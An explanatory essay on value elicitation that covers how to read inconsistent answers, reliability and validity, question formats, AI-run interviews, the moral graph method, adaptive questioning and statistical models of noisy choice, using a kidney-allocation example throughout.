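# Asking people what they value: noise and signal in their answers

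## What an answer can show about a value

Value elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they prefer or consider more important. Economists use it to put a price on clean lakes and clean air, which have no market price. Political scientists use it in opinion polls, and medical ethicists use it to learn how the public would allocate scarce organs. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people to choose the better of two replies, then train the model to write replies like the ones they chose. In all these fields, people contradict themselves. A person may give a different answer a month later, or when the question is reworded, and whoever uses the answers has to decide how to interpret the difference.

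Researchers call variation in people's answers noise when it does not reflect any difference in what the question asks about. The signal is the part of an answer that carries information about what the person prefers. The metaphor comes from radio and suggests that there is a clear preference beneath the noise, but this is disputed. The variation may come from the measurement, or the preference itself may be unsteady.

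A stated value is what a person says they prefer or find more important when asked. An underlying preference is the ranking or weighting that the person supposedly holds independently of any one question. Values are arguably more than preferences, since someone can care about fairness without having ranked any two particular patients. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on fitting AI systems to human values and found that most never define a value and use preferences as a stand-in, which risks reducing a complex, culturally situated idea to a choice between two options. But inconsistency is easiest to see in preferences between definite options, because two answers to the same comparison can contradict each other, while two descriptions of fairness rarely do.

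### Asking people and watching them

Instead of asking people what they value, researchers can watch what they do and infer a "revealed" preference from it. Economists have traditionally trusted conduct more because, as Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) note in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, behaviour has real consequences and talk usually has few. For example, a person who tells a survey that they would give fifty dollars to save a wetland doesn't have to pay it.

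It is still useful to ask people what they value, because their conduct has causes other than their preferences. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after joining the company. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were. Enrolment can hardly have shown what employees wanted in both cases. Smoking doesn't establish what smokers want either, since 70% of American smokers in a survey the paper cites said they wished to quit. On many questions, such as who should get a donated organ, most people have never made a choice that researchers could observe.

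Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared how well people's choices and their written instructions predict their later choices. In the experiment, 267 American adults chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and then made 13 new choices. A language model predicted 74% of the new choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions, although the instructions did better for about a quarter of participants. Two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting a preference into words, because instructions composed by an AI model did about as well as the choice data. Some of the errors under both methods may come from the participants' own inconsistency, since no model can predict every choice of a person who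 would not repeat all of their choices.

The lottery choices also show that asking people what they value can overlap with watching what they choose. The experimenters posed the choices as questions, but one of them could pay out, so the answers had consequences. In a survey about transplant patients, nobody receives a kidney as a result, so the answers are only stated values.

### Eight answers out of ten

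Suppose a researcher describes two patients to a volunteer and asks which should get the only available kidney. Patient A would gain more years of life from it, and patient B has waited longer. The researcher asks the same question on ten different days, with the same facts, and the volunteer chooses A eight times and B twice.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked real volunteers questions much like this one over two weeks. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, they measure such a record by its response stability, the share of repetitions on which a person gives their own most frequent answer. The volunteer's response stability here is 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, since with two options one of them must get at least half the answers, but someone who answered by tossing a coin each day for ten days would score about 62% on average. Roughly one in nine such people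 would score 80% or more. Eight out of ten therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the volunteer leans towards A.

There are three ways to interpret the two answers for B, and what someone should do with the record depends on which interpretation they accept.

On one account, the volunteer has a fixed preference for A and reported it with error. On two days the volunteer's attention lapsed, or a finger slipped, or the volunteer mixed up the columns. Formal noise models often start from this picture and treat each answer as a constant valuation plus a random error. If the account is right, whoever must decide should give the kidney to A and disregard the answers for B. If there are too few answers to be sure, more repetitions will help. When each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of ten answers will favor the wrong patient less than 1% of the time, and the count will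 tie about 3% of the time.

That arithmetic holds only if the errors are independent and have no common direction. Beshears and colleagues similarly say that averaging over many people recovers what they want only if their errors centre on zero. Their counterexample is workers putting retirement savings into their own employer's stock. Workers on average rate that stock as less risky than a diversified fund, so the average holding reflects this mistake. A volunteer who overlooks B's waiting time every day would likewise make the same error in all ten answers and get a high stability score.

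The answers may also vary because of the preference itself. The volunteer may have favoured B on those two days, perhaps after visiting somebody stuck on a waiting list, in which case all ten answers were accurate when given. Or the preference may be imprecise. The volunteer has never settled exactly how many years of waiting offset a year of life, and the two patients fall within the range they have left undecided, so the answer varies. In either case there is no mistake to correct, and repeating the question would give a more exact estimate of the 80% without showing which patient to choose. The person who must act needs a rule that cannot be derived from the answers, such as following the preference the volunteer has on the day of the operation, or the one they have most often. If the preference is imprecise, it may be more faithful to the volunteer to accept either patient and decide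 on some other basis.

On the remaining account, the volunteer had no preference between A and B before the researcher asked. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed two decades of experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences as they answer. The volunteer arrives with general concerns about saving lives and taking turns, then forms a preference based on whatever the description makes prominent. The eight-to-two record would then depend on both the volunteer and the question, and a description that listed waiting time first might have produced five to five.

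If people construct values as they answer, anyone who must act on the answers has to put more work into designing the question than into interpreting the replies. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argued that designers of surveys that put a dollar figure on environmental damage should work as architects who build a defensible expression of value. The designers had usually seen themselves as archaeologists uncovering a value that was already there. Among other requirements, the questions should bring out the several dimensions of what is at stake and leave out legally or ethically irrelevant considerations. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the architect image and proposed a "building code" for such questions. In the kidney case, an architect might take the volunteer through years of life and waiting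 time separately before asking for a choice. Such guidance would influence the answer, which is a concern, but if the construction account is right, a carelessly designed questionnaire influences an unguided answer just as much.

Slovic opens his review with a joke from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires, whom they use to describe three kinds of values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, like people who perceive and report a value with possible bias, as with body temperature. Another calls them as they are, like people who know a value directly, as with the multiplication table. The last says pitches are nothing until he calls them, which represents values that form when the question is asked. The umpire who calls pitches as they are is an odd fit for a record of eight to two. If the volunteer knows the preference directly and reports it correctly, the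 answers for B can only mean that the preference had changed, which is the same as the second account.

Boerstler and colleagues leave open whether volunteers' answers vary because their preferences change, because moods or whims intrude, or because something unrecorded in the surroundings plays a part. Ten answers to the same question cannot show which explanation is right, because each could produce an eight-to-two split. Boerstler and colleagues add that even if the preference is perfectly stable, a method whose results shift unpredictably is not a reliable way of finding it.

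### Reliability and validity

Reliability has an exact meaning in the theory of measurement. If each measured answer is the sum of a true score and an independent error, the reliability of a set of answers is

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

or, in words, the share of the variation that comes from differences in the thing measured. Suppose many people rate the importance of waiting time from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a variance of 100, of which 80 comes from lasting differences between the raters and 20 from day-to-day error. The reliability is 0.8. The resemblance to the volunteer's 80% is an accident. Response stability describes one person and one question, while reliability describes a whole set of answers, and it goes up when the people in the set differ more from one another, even if each of them is exactly as erratic as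 before.

An answer is valid if it measures the value that the researcher thinks it measures. Even consistent answers can fail this test. For example, a rater whom a company asks to pick the more helpful of two chatbot replies might take "helpful" to mean "friendly in tone". The rater would pick the friendlier reply today and again next month, so the ratings would be highly reliable, but they would not measure helpfulness as the company meant it. Repeating the question would not reveal the problem, because the rater would misread "helpful" the same way each time.

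Gregory and colleagues report a real case of the same kind, from a 1979 experiment. Respondents rated how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss of money. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If the respondents had had dollar values in mind, the second group's multipliers should have been a hundred times larger, but they were almost the same. A death from alcohol was rated at 0.91 of the standard in one group and 0.89 in the other, which makes it worth $910,000 or $8,900. Across all 34 causes, the two groups' average multipliers correlated at 0.94. The groups therefore agreed closely about which deaths are worse, but their answers did not measure dollar values, and a researcher who had used only one of the standards would have seen no sign of this problem.

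### Four kinds of inconsistency

The volunteer's answers were inconsistent over time: an eight one day and a two on another, to the same question. This kind of inconsistency looks the most like random error, and we learn the least from it about where the error is.

Answers can also change with the wording. The standard theory of rational choice assumes description invariance, which means preferences should not depend on how someone describes the options. Gregory and colleagues recall an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which preferences between two public health programmes reversed when the description switched from lives saved to lives lost.

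Changing a question's format means changing the kind of response it calls for, for example from a choice to a price. Procedure invariance is the assumption that such a change makes no difference. Slovic describes a test of it in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when the same players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet.

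Linked choices can be inconsistent even when each answer is unobjectionable on its own. Suppose a person prefers patient A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking of the three patients fits all three answers, so they break transitivity, an axiom, or rule, of consistent choice.

The casino result looks like a cycle because the player chooses the safe bet over the long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot. It is a true cycle only if the stated price is worth exactly as much to the player as the bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found that the main cause was the switch from choosing to pricing, above all because people overprice the long shot. Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals in their data came from intransitive preferences.

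Effects of wording and format provide evidence about the three accounts that change over time does not. Independent slips would scatter, but these answers lean heavily in one direction. A defender of fixed preferences can still say that one format is biased, but must then say which one, and the data don't show which. Slovic points out that calling a bet "overpriced" does not establish that the choice is the true preference and the price the distortion. But he also notes that economists finally eliminated such reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The players could have discovered what they had preferred all along, but they could equally have learned to avoid the penalties.

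### One person's inconsistency and many people's disagreement

All four kinds occur within one person. They differ from disagreement between people, although the two can look identical in a table of results. Suppose a hundred people answer the kidney question once and eighty choose A. Perhaps those eighty would choose A every day and the other twenty would choose B every day. Or all hundred may be like the volunteer, and about twenty happened to answer on one of their B days. Whoever writes the allocation rule has to decide what is owed to a minority with a settled view, but such a minority exists only in the first case.

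Real data also show that people can disagree with each other while each answers fairly consistently. In one scenario used by Boerstler and colleagues, the group's answers split 53% to 47%, yet the average participant gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. In most surveys about moral preferences for AI systems, each person answers each question only once, so researchers can't tell from the results whether people disagree with each other or are individually undecided.

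## Ways of asking, and how to choose the next question

Repeating every question would show which people are undecided, but it would at least double the number of questions. The format of a question also determines which inconsistencies can appear.

### Ratings and choices

On a rating scale, respondents give each item a number, for example rating the importance of waiting time from 0 to 100 or their agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. Ratings are quick to collect, and the difference between two ratings seems to show how much more one item matters. But respondents decide for themselves what a 70 means, so one person's 70 may be another's 50. They can also rate everything as important. If a volunteer rates waiting time and years of life gained at 90 each, we still don't know whether they would give a kidney to the patient who has waited longer or the one who would gain more years.

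Ratings are less reliable when they crowd together at the top of the scale. In *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), two coders rated several hundred interview answers from 1 to 5. When they judged how specific an answer was, they gave the same score 53% of the time, and their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. When they judged whether an answer was on topic, they gave the same score 93% of the time, but the corrected figure was only 0.37 because almost every answer received a 5, leaving little variation for them to agree on. A survey in which nearly everyone rates honesty at 5 has the same problem, because the true scores barely vary and even small errors make up most of the variation.

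Pairwise choice avoids the question of what the numbers mean. The respondent picks one of two options, and a series of such choices produces a ranking. But a single choice doesn't show how strong the preference is, since a volunteer who finds patient A slightly more deserving gives the same answer as one who finds A far more deserving. Models such as Bradley-Terry can estimate the distance between options, though, from how often people choose each one. Forcing a choice also adds noise if the preference is imprecise, because someone who would accept either patient still has to name one.

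Ten options make 45 pairs, which is a lot to ask of one person. A sorting procedure called merge sort can rank the ten with at most 25 comparisons. It relies on the assumption that a respondent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so that the third question can be skipped. But the skipped questions are the ones that could have revealed a cycle, such as a respondent who would have chosen C over A. The resulting ranking therefore looks perfectly consistent even when the respondent's preferences are not.

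In a choice experiment, the options have several features, each of which can take several levels. The kidney survey by Boerstler and colleagues worked this way. One of its pairs described each patient by weekly working hours, years of life gained, elderly dependants and years of waiting. From many such choices, a researcher can estimate a weight for each feature, usually by assuming that a patient's total value is a weighted sum:

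value = w₁ × years of life gained + w₂ × years waiting + ...

If a year of life has a weight of 0.6 and a year of waiting a weight of 0.2, three years of waiting offset one year of life. The weights also predict how the volunteer would choose between patients the volunteer never saw.

The format can fail because it relies on a weighted sum. A phone that comes in two brands, three shapes, three sizes and four amounts of memory has 72 versions, so experimenters show respondents only a selection. Often the selection is just large enough to estimate each feature's separate effect, which works only if the features don't interact. Suppose volunteers care about dependants mainly when the patient is young. The estimated weights will then be biased, and experimenters can't detect the problem from the data, because the design left out the combinations that would have shown it. Another problem is that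 the most informative pairs, which differ in every feature at once, are tiring to compare, and some respondents switch to a shortcut such as always choosing the cheapest phone.

### Money, risk and years of life

In a willingness-to-pay question, people state the most they would pay for something, such as a cleaner lake. The answer is in money, so a government can compare it with the cost of the cleaning. But the answer also depends on what the person can afford, so adding up the answers gives rich respondents more influence. Some people answer zero because they think the polluter should pay, and their zeros look the same as those of people who don't care about the lake.

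Health economists rate life with an illness on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. In the standard gamble, they ask the respondent to compare living with the illness for certain to a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills immediately. They vary p until the respondent finds the two equally good. The gamble is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so p is the value of living with the illness. In the time trade-off, the respondent compares ten years with the illness to a shorter time in full health. Someone who finds seven healthy years equally good values life with the illness at 7/10, or 0.7.

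The time trade-off and the standard gamble can produce different numbers for a person who makes no mistakes. Suppose a woman with chronic back pain considers a year with pain 0.8 times as good as a healthy year, and that she discounts the future by 5% a year. In the time trade-off, she gives up the most distant years, which she cares about less, so she would accept about 7.6 healthy years in place of ten years with pain. Her measured value is therefore 0.76. In the standard gamble, she may dread the chance of immediate death so much that she refuses any treatment with less than a 90% chance of success, which makes her value 0.9. She would give the same two answers every time, so asking her again wouldn't narrow the gap. Averaging them gives 0.83, which reflects both her impatience and her fear of risk.

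Both formats also fail when someone refuses to trade. A respondent who won't accept any risk of death or give up a single month gets a value of 1 for an illness they would prefer not to have.

### Asking how many times more valuable something is

In a ratio question, people state directly how strongly they prefer one item to another. In 2021, Nuño Sempere built a small web tool for this, the Utility Function Extractor, and described it in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions*. The user sees two items and enters how many times more valuable one is than the other. The items can be pieces of research, policies, or the moral weights that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses to compare benefits such as saving a life and raising an income. The tool ranks the items by merge sort and then places them on a common scale.

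Numerical answers can be inconsistent even when the ranking is consistent. In Sempere's example, a user judged one document about 50 times as valuable as a blog comment, and another document 100 times as valuable as the first. The better document should then be worth about 5,000 comments, but the user put it at about 1,000. An earlier run with the same items had produced fairly different ratios, which were more consistent with each other. Sempere concluded that it would be worth repeating the exercise at different times to find out how noisy a user's estimates are. The earlier run also shows that internal consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, since the user later gave different ratios despite the consistency of the first set.

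Comparing every item with one fixed reference, such as a year of healthy life, would be simpler. Sempere points out that this would hide inconsistencies, because no two answers could conflict, and that a different reference might give different results. His tool leaves users to revise their answers after seeing the inconsistencies.

One can also reconcile the ratios mechanically. Suppose a person judges A to be 3 times as valuable as B, B to be 4 times as valuable as C, and A to be 20 times as valuable as C. The first two answers imply that A is 12 times as valuable as C, so the direct answer is too high by a factor of 20/12, or about 1.67. Logarithms turn the multiplication of ratios into addition, so the gap becomes ln 20 − ln 12 = 0.511, which can be split equally among the three answers. This means multiplying the two smaller ratios by the cube root of 1.67, about 1.186, and dividing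 the largest by the same number. The adjusted ratios are 3.56, 4.74 and 16.87, and the first two now multiply to give the third, apart from rounding.

This is the least-squares solution, the consistent set of ratios with the smallest sum of squared changes in the logarithms. It is a good estimate if the errors are independent, have no common direction (a person is as likely to double a ratio as to halve it), and are equally large in proportion for every comparison. The last assumption is doubtful here, because a ratio of 20 is probably harder to judge than a ratio of 3. If the typical error on the A to C question is twice as large as on the others, its variance is four times as large, and that answer should be adjusted to close four sixths of the gap.

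| Comparison | Person's answer | Equal errors | Error on A to C twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3.56 | 3.27 |
| B to C | 4 | 4.74 | 4.36 |
| A to C | 20 | 16.87 | 14.23 |

We cannot tell from the three answers which column is right, because their one discrepancy would look the same whichever answer was wrong. If the person systematically exaggerates large ratios, the errors all go in the same direction and every column is too high. If comparing A with C directly brings up a consideration that the other two comparisons do not, there may be no error to spread among the answers, because the person may not have a single scale for all three items.

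Logarithms also help when combining several people's answers. Suppose one person considers A four times as valuable as B, and another considers B four times as valuable as A. The ordinary average of 4 and 1/4 is 2.125, so A seems about twice as valuable as B. But if A is the reference, the same calculation makes B seem about twice as valuable as A. Sempere warns that averaging ratios may be very sensitive to the choice of reference. Averaging the logarithms gives a ratio of 1 in both cases, although that result doesn't show that the two people disagree about which is more valuable.

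### Open interviews

All of these formats require the researcher to decide beforehand what respondents might care about. In an open interview, people answer in their own words and the interviewer follows up, so they may give reasons that no questionnaire included. But to compare many people, someone has to sort the transcripts into categories, and sorting errors add to any noise already in the answers.

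Interviews used to be too expensive for large samples, but language models can now conduct them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested its interview software in 1,250 interviews with professionals before using it to interview Claude users in December 2025. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on the December interviews. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part within a week. One question was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude sorted the answers by what people wanted most.

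With so many respondents, random error in the totals is tiny. But Claude conducted the interviews and classified the answers, so if it tends to steer people towards some topics or read vague answers a certain way, it does so in all 80,000 interviews. Anthropic's researchers check and interpret the results alongside the software, which should catch some of this bias. All the participants were Claude users, so their hopes for AI may not be typical.

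Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to be interviewed by text chat, either by one of two trained but non-expert people or by a small open language model with 7 billion parameters. The interviews were about how students seek help with their studies, so the results apply to values only by analogy. The model asked an average of 31 questions per interview and the humans asked 14, mainly because the model took 3 seconds to write a follow-up and the humans took 39. Students wrote 65% more text for the model. Their individual answers were shorter (112 characters against 150), but that difference could be due to chance. Answers were about equally specific, averaging 3.6 for the model and 3.8 for the humans on the five-point scale, though with so few students a human advantage of 0.7 points remains possible. The comparison excludes four interviews from the first day, when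 the model malfunctioned and repeated its questions.

Five of the 20 students who chatted with the model skipped questions, 22 times in all, while none of the 21 who chatted with a human did. Guven and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the model. They suggest that refusing a machine may be less awkward, or that the many follow-ups felt repetitive. For someone studying values, skipping could be useful, because a person with no opinion can skip the question instead of inventing an answer to be polite.

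*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared five AI interviewers that all ran on the same language model. Its 450 participants talked about obesity, Asian American identity and politics, or the use of AI at work. In the interviews that participants rated worst, the most common fault was repetitive questioning. One participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question." The interviewer that gathered the most relevant material asked specific questions about each subtopic, probed when details were missing, and clearly announced when it was moving on.

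This makes it hard to measure noise within an interview. Asking again is the most direct test of whether an answer is stable, but in conversation a repeated question implies that the first answer wasn't good enough. The person may get annoyed or change the answer to satisfy the interviewer. A second interview some weeks later would avoid the problem, but it would double the cost.

Ivey and colleagues also built simulated participants to test interviewers more cheaply. Across 12 measures, the simulated results correlated with the human ones at 0.86 on average, but the correlation was only 0.60 for how comfortable participants felt. Real people who were uneasy with a sensitive question often didn't tell the interviewer but mentioned it in a survey afterwards, whereas simulated participants objected immediately. A transcript can therefore look fine even when the person was holding something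 back.

*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI systems that interview people by voice, recommends them for sensitive topics, where people may give a human interviewer the answer that sounds respectable. It also recommends them where follow-up questions are not pivotal. That is a problem for research on values, where follow-ups are the main reason to hold an interview.

### The moral graph

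In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used interviews to find out which considerations people think should guide a chatbot. They argue that what people call their values is often a slogan or a policy. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. When you pick a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, you check that it is open and quiet enough for a personal conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value, because it concerns something you care about beyond the choice itself.

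Each participant picked one of three questions that somebody might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and one from a person who wanted to know which weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asked what the reply should take into account. If a participant answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about a time when they had lived by that belief, or about somebody they admired for it and what that person would pay attention to. GPT-4 then wrote a "values card" based on the conversation, with a title, a summary and a list of things to attend to. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. The cards can separate values that share a name. For example, one card about honesty lists precise phrasing and chances for the other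 person to speak, while another lists doubts about one's own evidence.

The researchers then linked the cards to each other. GPT-4 generated short stories about a fictional person who moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value's card to the second's for that context, for example advising someone in distress. The cards and arrows form the moral graph. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, which gives a card a high score if arrows lead to it from other cards with high scores.

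They tried this on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. 97% of participants arrived at a values card, and the typical session took 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% considered their own card's position in the graph fair. Klingefjord and colleagues also report that "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who had considered an abortion, climbed to the top of the PageRank ranking as more votes came in but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. They interpret this as relevant experience rising to the top without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are, but it is only one value in one scenario.

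The approval figures show that people accepted the result, but they don't measure whether each person would get the same card again. If a second interview a month later produced a different card, the person might approve of that one too. Researchers would have to interview people again to find out how stable the cards are.

It is also hard to know how much of the agreement comes from GPT-4, which phrased the cards and was prompted to write stories in which the change looked like a gain in wisdom. A participant who says "yes" may be agreeing that the story is persuasive. One could test this by showing other participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If a majority again saw a gain in wisdom, the arrow would reflect the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the risk of model bias but leave measuring it to later work.

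Participants also saw cards that others had written for a different scenario, and they endorsed these about as often (38.3%) as cards written for their own scenario (38.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. But the cards may be so agreeable that people endorse them regardless of the situation, especially since the researchers had picked cards resembling the participant's own.

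Much of the disagreement about abortion disappears in the graph because the method changes the question. Two people who want opposite laws may agree that a frightened girl needs someone to listen to her. This agreement is useful for writing a chatbot's reply, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement about the law. In about 4% of cases, no value could reconcile the two sides, and the researchers left the conflict out of the graph.

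### Choosing the next question

After choosing a format, a researcher still has to decide which questions to ask. If patients are described by four features with ten levels each, there are 10,000 possible patients and about 50 million pairs. A volunteer might answer fifty of them. Picking the fifty at random wastes some, because in many pairs one patient is better on nearly every feature, so the answer is predictable.

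Adaptive questioning, which computer scientists call active learning, uses the answers so far to choose the next question. The researcher starts with a list of candidate sets of weights that the volunteer might hold and gives each set a probability. A program then searches for the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty most, and updates the probabilities after the volunteer answers. In the ideal case, each answer eliminates half the candidates, so ten answers can single out one set of weights from a thousand.

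The updates follow Bayes' rule. Suppose there are only two candidates, and they are equally likely. On hypothesis L the volunteer cares mainly about years of life, and on hypothesis W mainly about waiting time. Patient A would gain more years and patient B has waited longer, so L predicts A and W predicts B. The researcher assumes that volunteers give the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the volunteer picks A, the probability of L becomes

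(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

and W falls to 0.1. Suppose the volunteer then answers a similar question in favour of B. This has a probability of 10% under L and 90% under W, so the probability of L is now

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

and the researcher is back at 50 to 50. If the answer had been A again, L would have risen to about 99%.

With an assumed error rate of zero, the first answer raises the probability of L to 100% and rules out W permanently, however many later answers favor B. When the volunteer then picks B, which has zero probability under L, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. Assuming a small error rate is therefore much safer than assuming none.

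A positive error rate protects against occasional slips, but not against a mistake the volunteer makes every time. If a volunteer who favours waiting time mixed up the columns three times in a row, the probability of L would rise to 99.9%.

To choose the question, the program needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy, in bits, which is 1 when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. The expected gain from a question is

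gain = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of each hypothesis's prediction

In the example, L predicts A with 90% probability and W predicts it with 10%, so the averaged prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each hypothesis's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The expected gain from asking the question is the difference, 0.53 bits. If two patients are so evenly matched that both hypotheses give each answer a 50% probability, the averaged prediction is again 50%, but each hypothesis's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The best questions are those where each hypothesis strongly predicts a different answer.

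### What happens when the assumptions fail

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested whether adaptive questioning still helps when people's moral preferences are less orderly than the method assumes. They simulated volunteers, most of them with a fixed weight for each feature, and had each one answer 5 to 50 pairwise comparisons. They measured how well the weights estimated from those answers predicted each volunteer's answers to 1,000 new comparisons, averaging over 50 volunteers in each condition.

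They compared three ways of choosing questions. The baseline picked pairs at random. A Bayesian method picked the pair with the highest expected gain, as described above. A "version-space" method fitted a dividing line between the pairs in which the volunteer had chosen the first patient and those in which they had chosen the second, then picked the new pair closest to the line. Both adaptive methods beat random questions as long as the volunteers' preferences were stable.

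In the first set of simulations, the volunteers changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some dropped all features except the one they had cared about most, others went from one feature to many, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well. When volunteers dropped to one feature after 10 questions, it was ahead of random questioning again within 10 more. But with ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods were often no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes worse. All the methods fit their estimates to outdated answers, but these answers do extra harm in the adaptive methods, which also use them to choose new questions. Those questions may then be informative about weights the volunteer no longer holds.

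The model class is wrong when the researcher looks for the volunteer's rule among rules of the wrong kind. The program always looked for a weighted sum. Some simulated volunteers instead followed if-then rules, such as favouring anyone over 50 regardless of exact age. For others, the importance of one feature depended on another, or they used information that the program didn't have. The further the volunteers departed from a weighted sum, the less adaptive questioning helped. When they followed if-then rules and the patients had only a few features, adaptive questioning did about as well as asking at random, or worse. More questions could not solve this, because the program could at best find the weighted sum closest to the volunteer's actual rule.

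Keswani and colleagues then added noise in two ways. In some simulations, the volunteer had fixed weights and a random error disturbed each comparison, as in a random utility model. The Bayesian method beat random questions even with a lot of noise, and could do so after only 20 comparisons. The version-space method lost its advantage as the noise grew, probably because it picks pairs that are nearly tied, where a small error is enough to flip the answer.

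In other simulations, the volunteer drew new weights around a central value for every question and then followed them exactly, as in a random preference model. Neither adaptive method did noticeably better than random questions at almost any level of noise. When the weights are fixed, a program can get a reliable answer by choosing two patients who differ a lot, because the difference in value outweighs the error. This doesn't work when the weights shift, because doubling the differences between the patients also doubles the effect of a change in the weights.

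The two results are not fully comparable. Both kinds of noise have a parameter σ, but the random preference simulations apply it to the weights, which are then multiplied by the differences between the patients. If the features are spread evenly from 1 to 10, as in the general set-up, the same σ disturbs a comparison about four times as much as in the random utility simulations. Some of the gap may therefore come from the amount of noise rather than its kind.

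These simulations involved no real people, and human moral reasoning may be more complicated than any of the rules the simulated volunteers followed. But the results show that researchers need to know something about the source of the noise before choosing a method. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight or ignoring the first few, which would help if preferences settle down during the session. If preferences were stable all along, doing this would waste good data. Researchers could get some idea of whether preferences changed by repeating a few early questions near the end, although this would use up some of the questions that adaptive questioning was supposed to save.

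## Statistical models of inconsistent answers

Keswani and colleagues had to choose what kind of noise to give their simulated volunteers, and whether adaptive questioning was worth using depended on that choice. Researchers who analyse real answers make the same choice when they pick a statistical model, usually without knowing what kind of noise their respondents have. They mostly use one of four models or a mix of them. All four can account for a volunteer who gives the kidney to patient A eight times out of ten, but the randomness has a different source in each, so the same record leads to different conclusions about what the volunteer prefers.

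### Four readings of eight out of ten

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the oldest of the four in 1927. Each option has a fixed value, and a random error disturbs the comparison each time someone makes it. If u(A) and u(B) are the values and ε is the error, the volunteer picks A whenever

u(A) − u(B) + ε > 0

Thurstone's errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. This gives the probit model:

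P(A) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z. Since Φ(0.84) is 0.80, a volunteer who picks A 80% of the time values A more than B by 0.84σ. On the two days when the volunteer picked B, the error favoured B by more than this gap.

The logit model has the same structure, but its error curve has slightly fatter tails and its formula is easier to work with:

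P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)) / s))

The number s sets the size of the errors, and the gap equals s times the natural logarithm of the odds. The volunteer's odds of picking A over B are 8 to 2, so the gap is s times ln 4, or about 1.39s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used an equivalent formula in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons, and the psychologist Duncan Luce built a general theory of choice on it in 1959. In Luce's version, each option has a positive weight, and the probability of picking an option is proportional to its weight. The volunteer's choices give A four times the weight of B. Developers of language models often fit the same formula to raters' choices between replies.

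The logit gap of 1.39 and the probit gap of 0.84 are in different units. The standard deviation of a logit error is about 1.81s, so the logit gap is 0.76 standard deviations, close to the probit figure.

In the tremble model, the volunteer has a fixed preference and usually follows it, but with a fixed probability τ the volunteer answers at random, as if tossing a coin. Someone who prefers A then picks it with probability

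P(A) = (1 − τ) + τ/2 = 1 − τ/2

For this to equal 0.8, τ must be 0.4. The volunteer answers at random on four days out of ten, and chooses A on two of those. The formula does not include the size of the gap, so we cannot tell from the record whether the volunteer finds A slightly or vastly more deserving.

The random preference model, which some of the simulated volunteers followed, has no errors, only a ranking drawn afresh before each answer:

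P(A) = probability of drawing a ranking with A above B

The economists Henry Block and Jacob Marschak studied models of this kind in 1960. On this interpretation, the volunteer ranked A higher on 80% of occasions and B higher on 20%, and answered correctly every time.

### Telling the models apart

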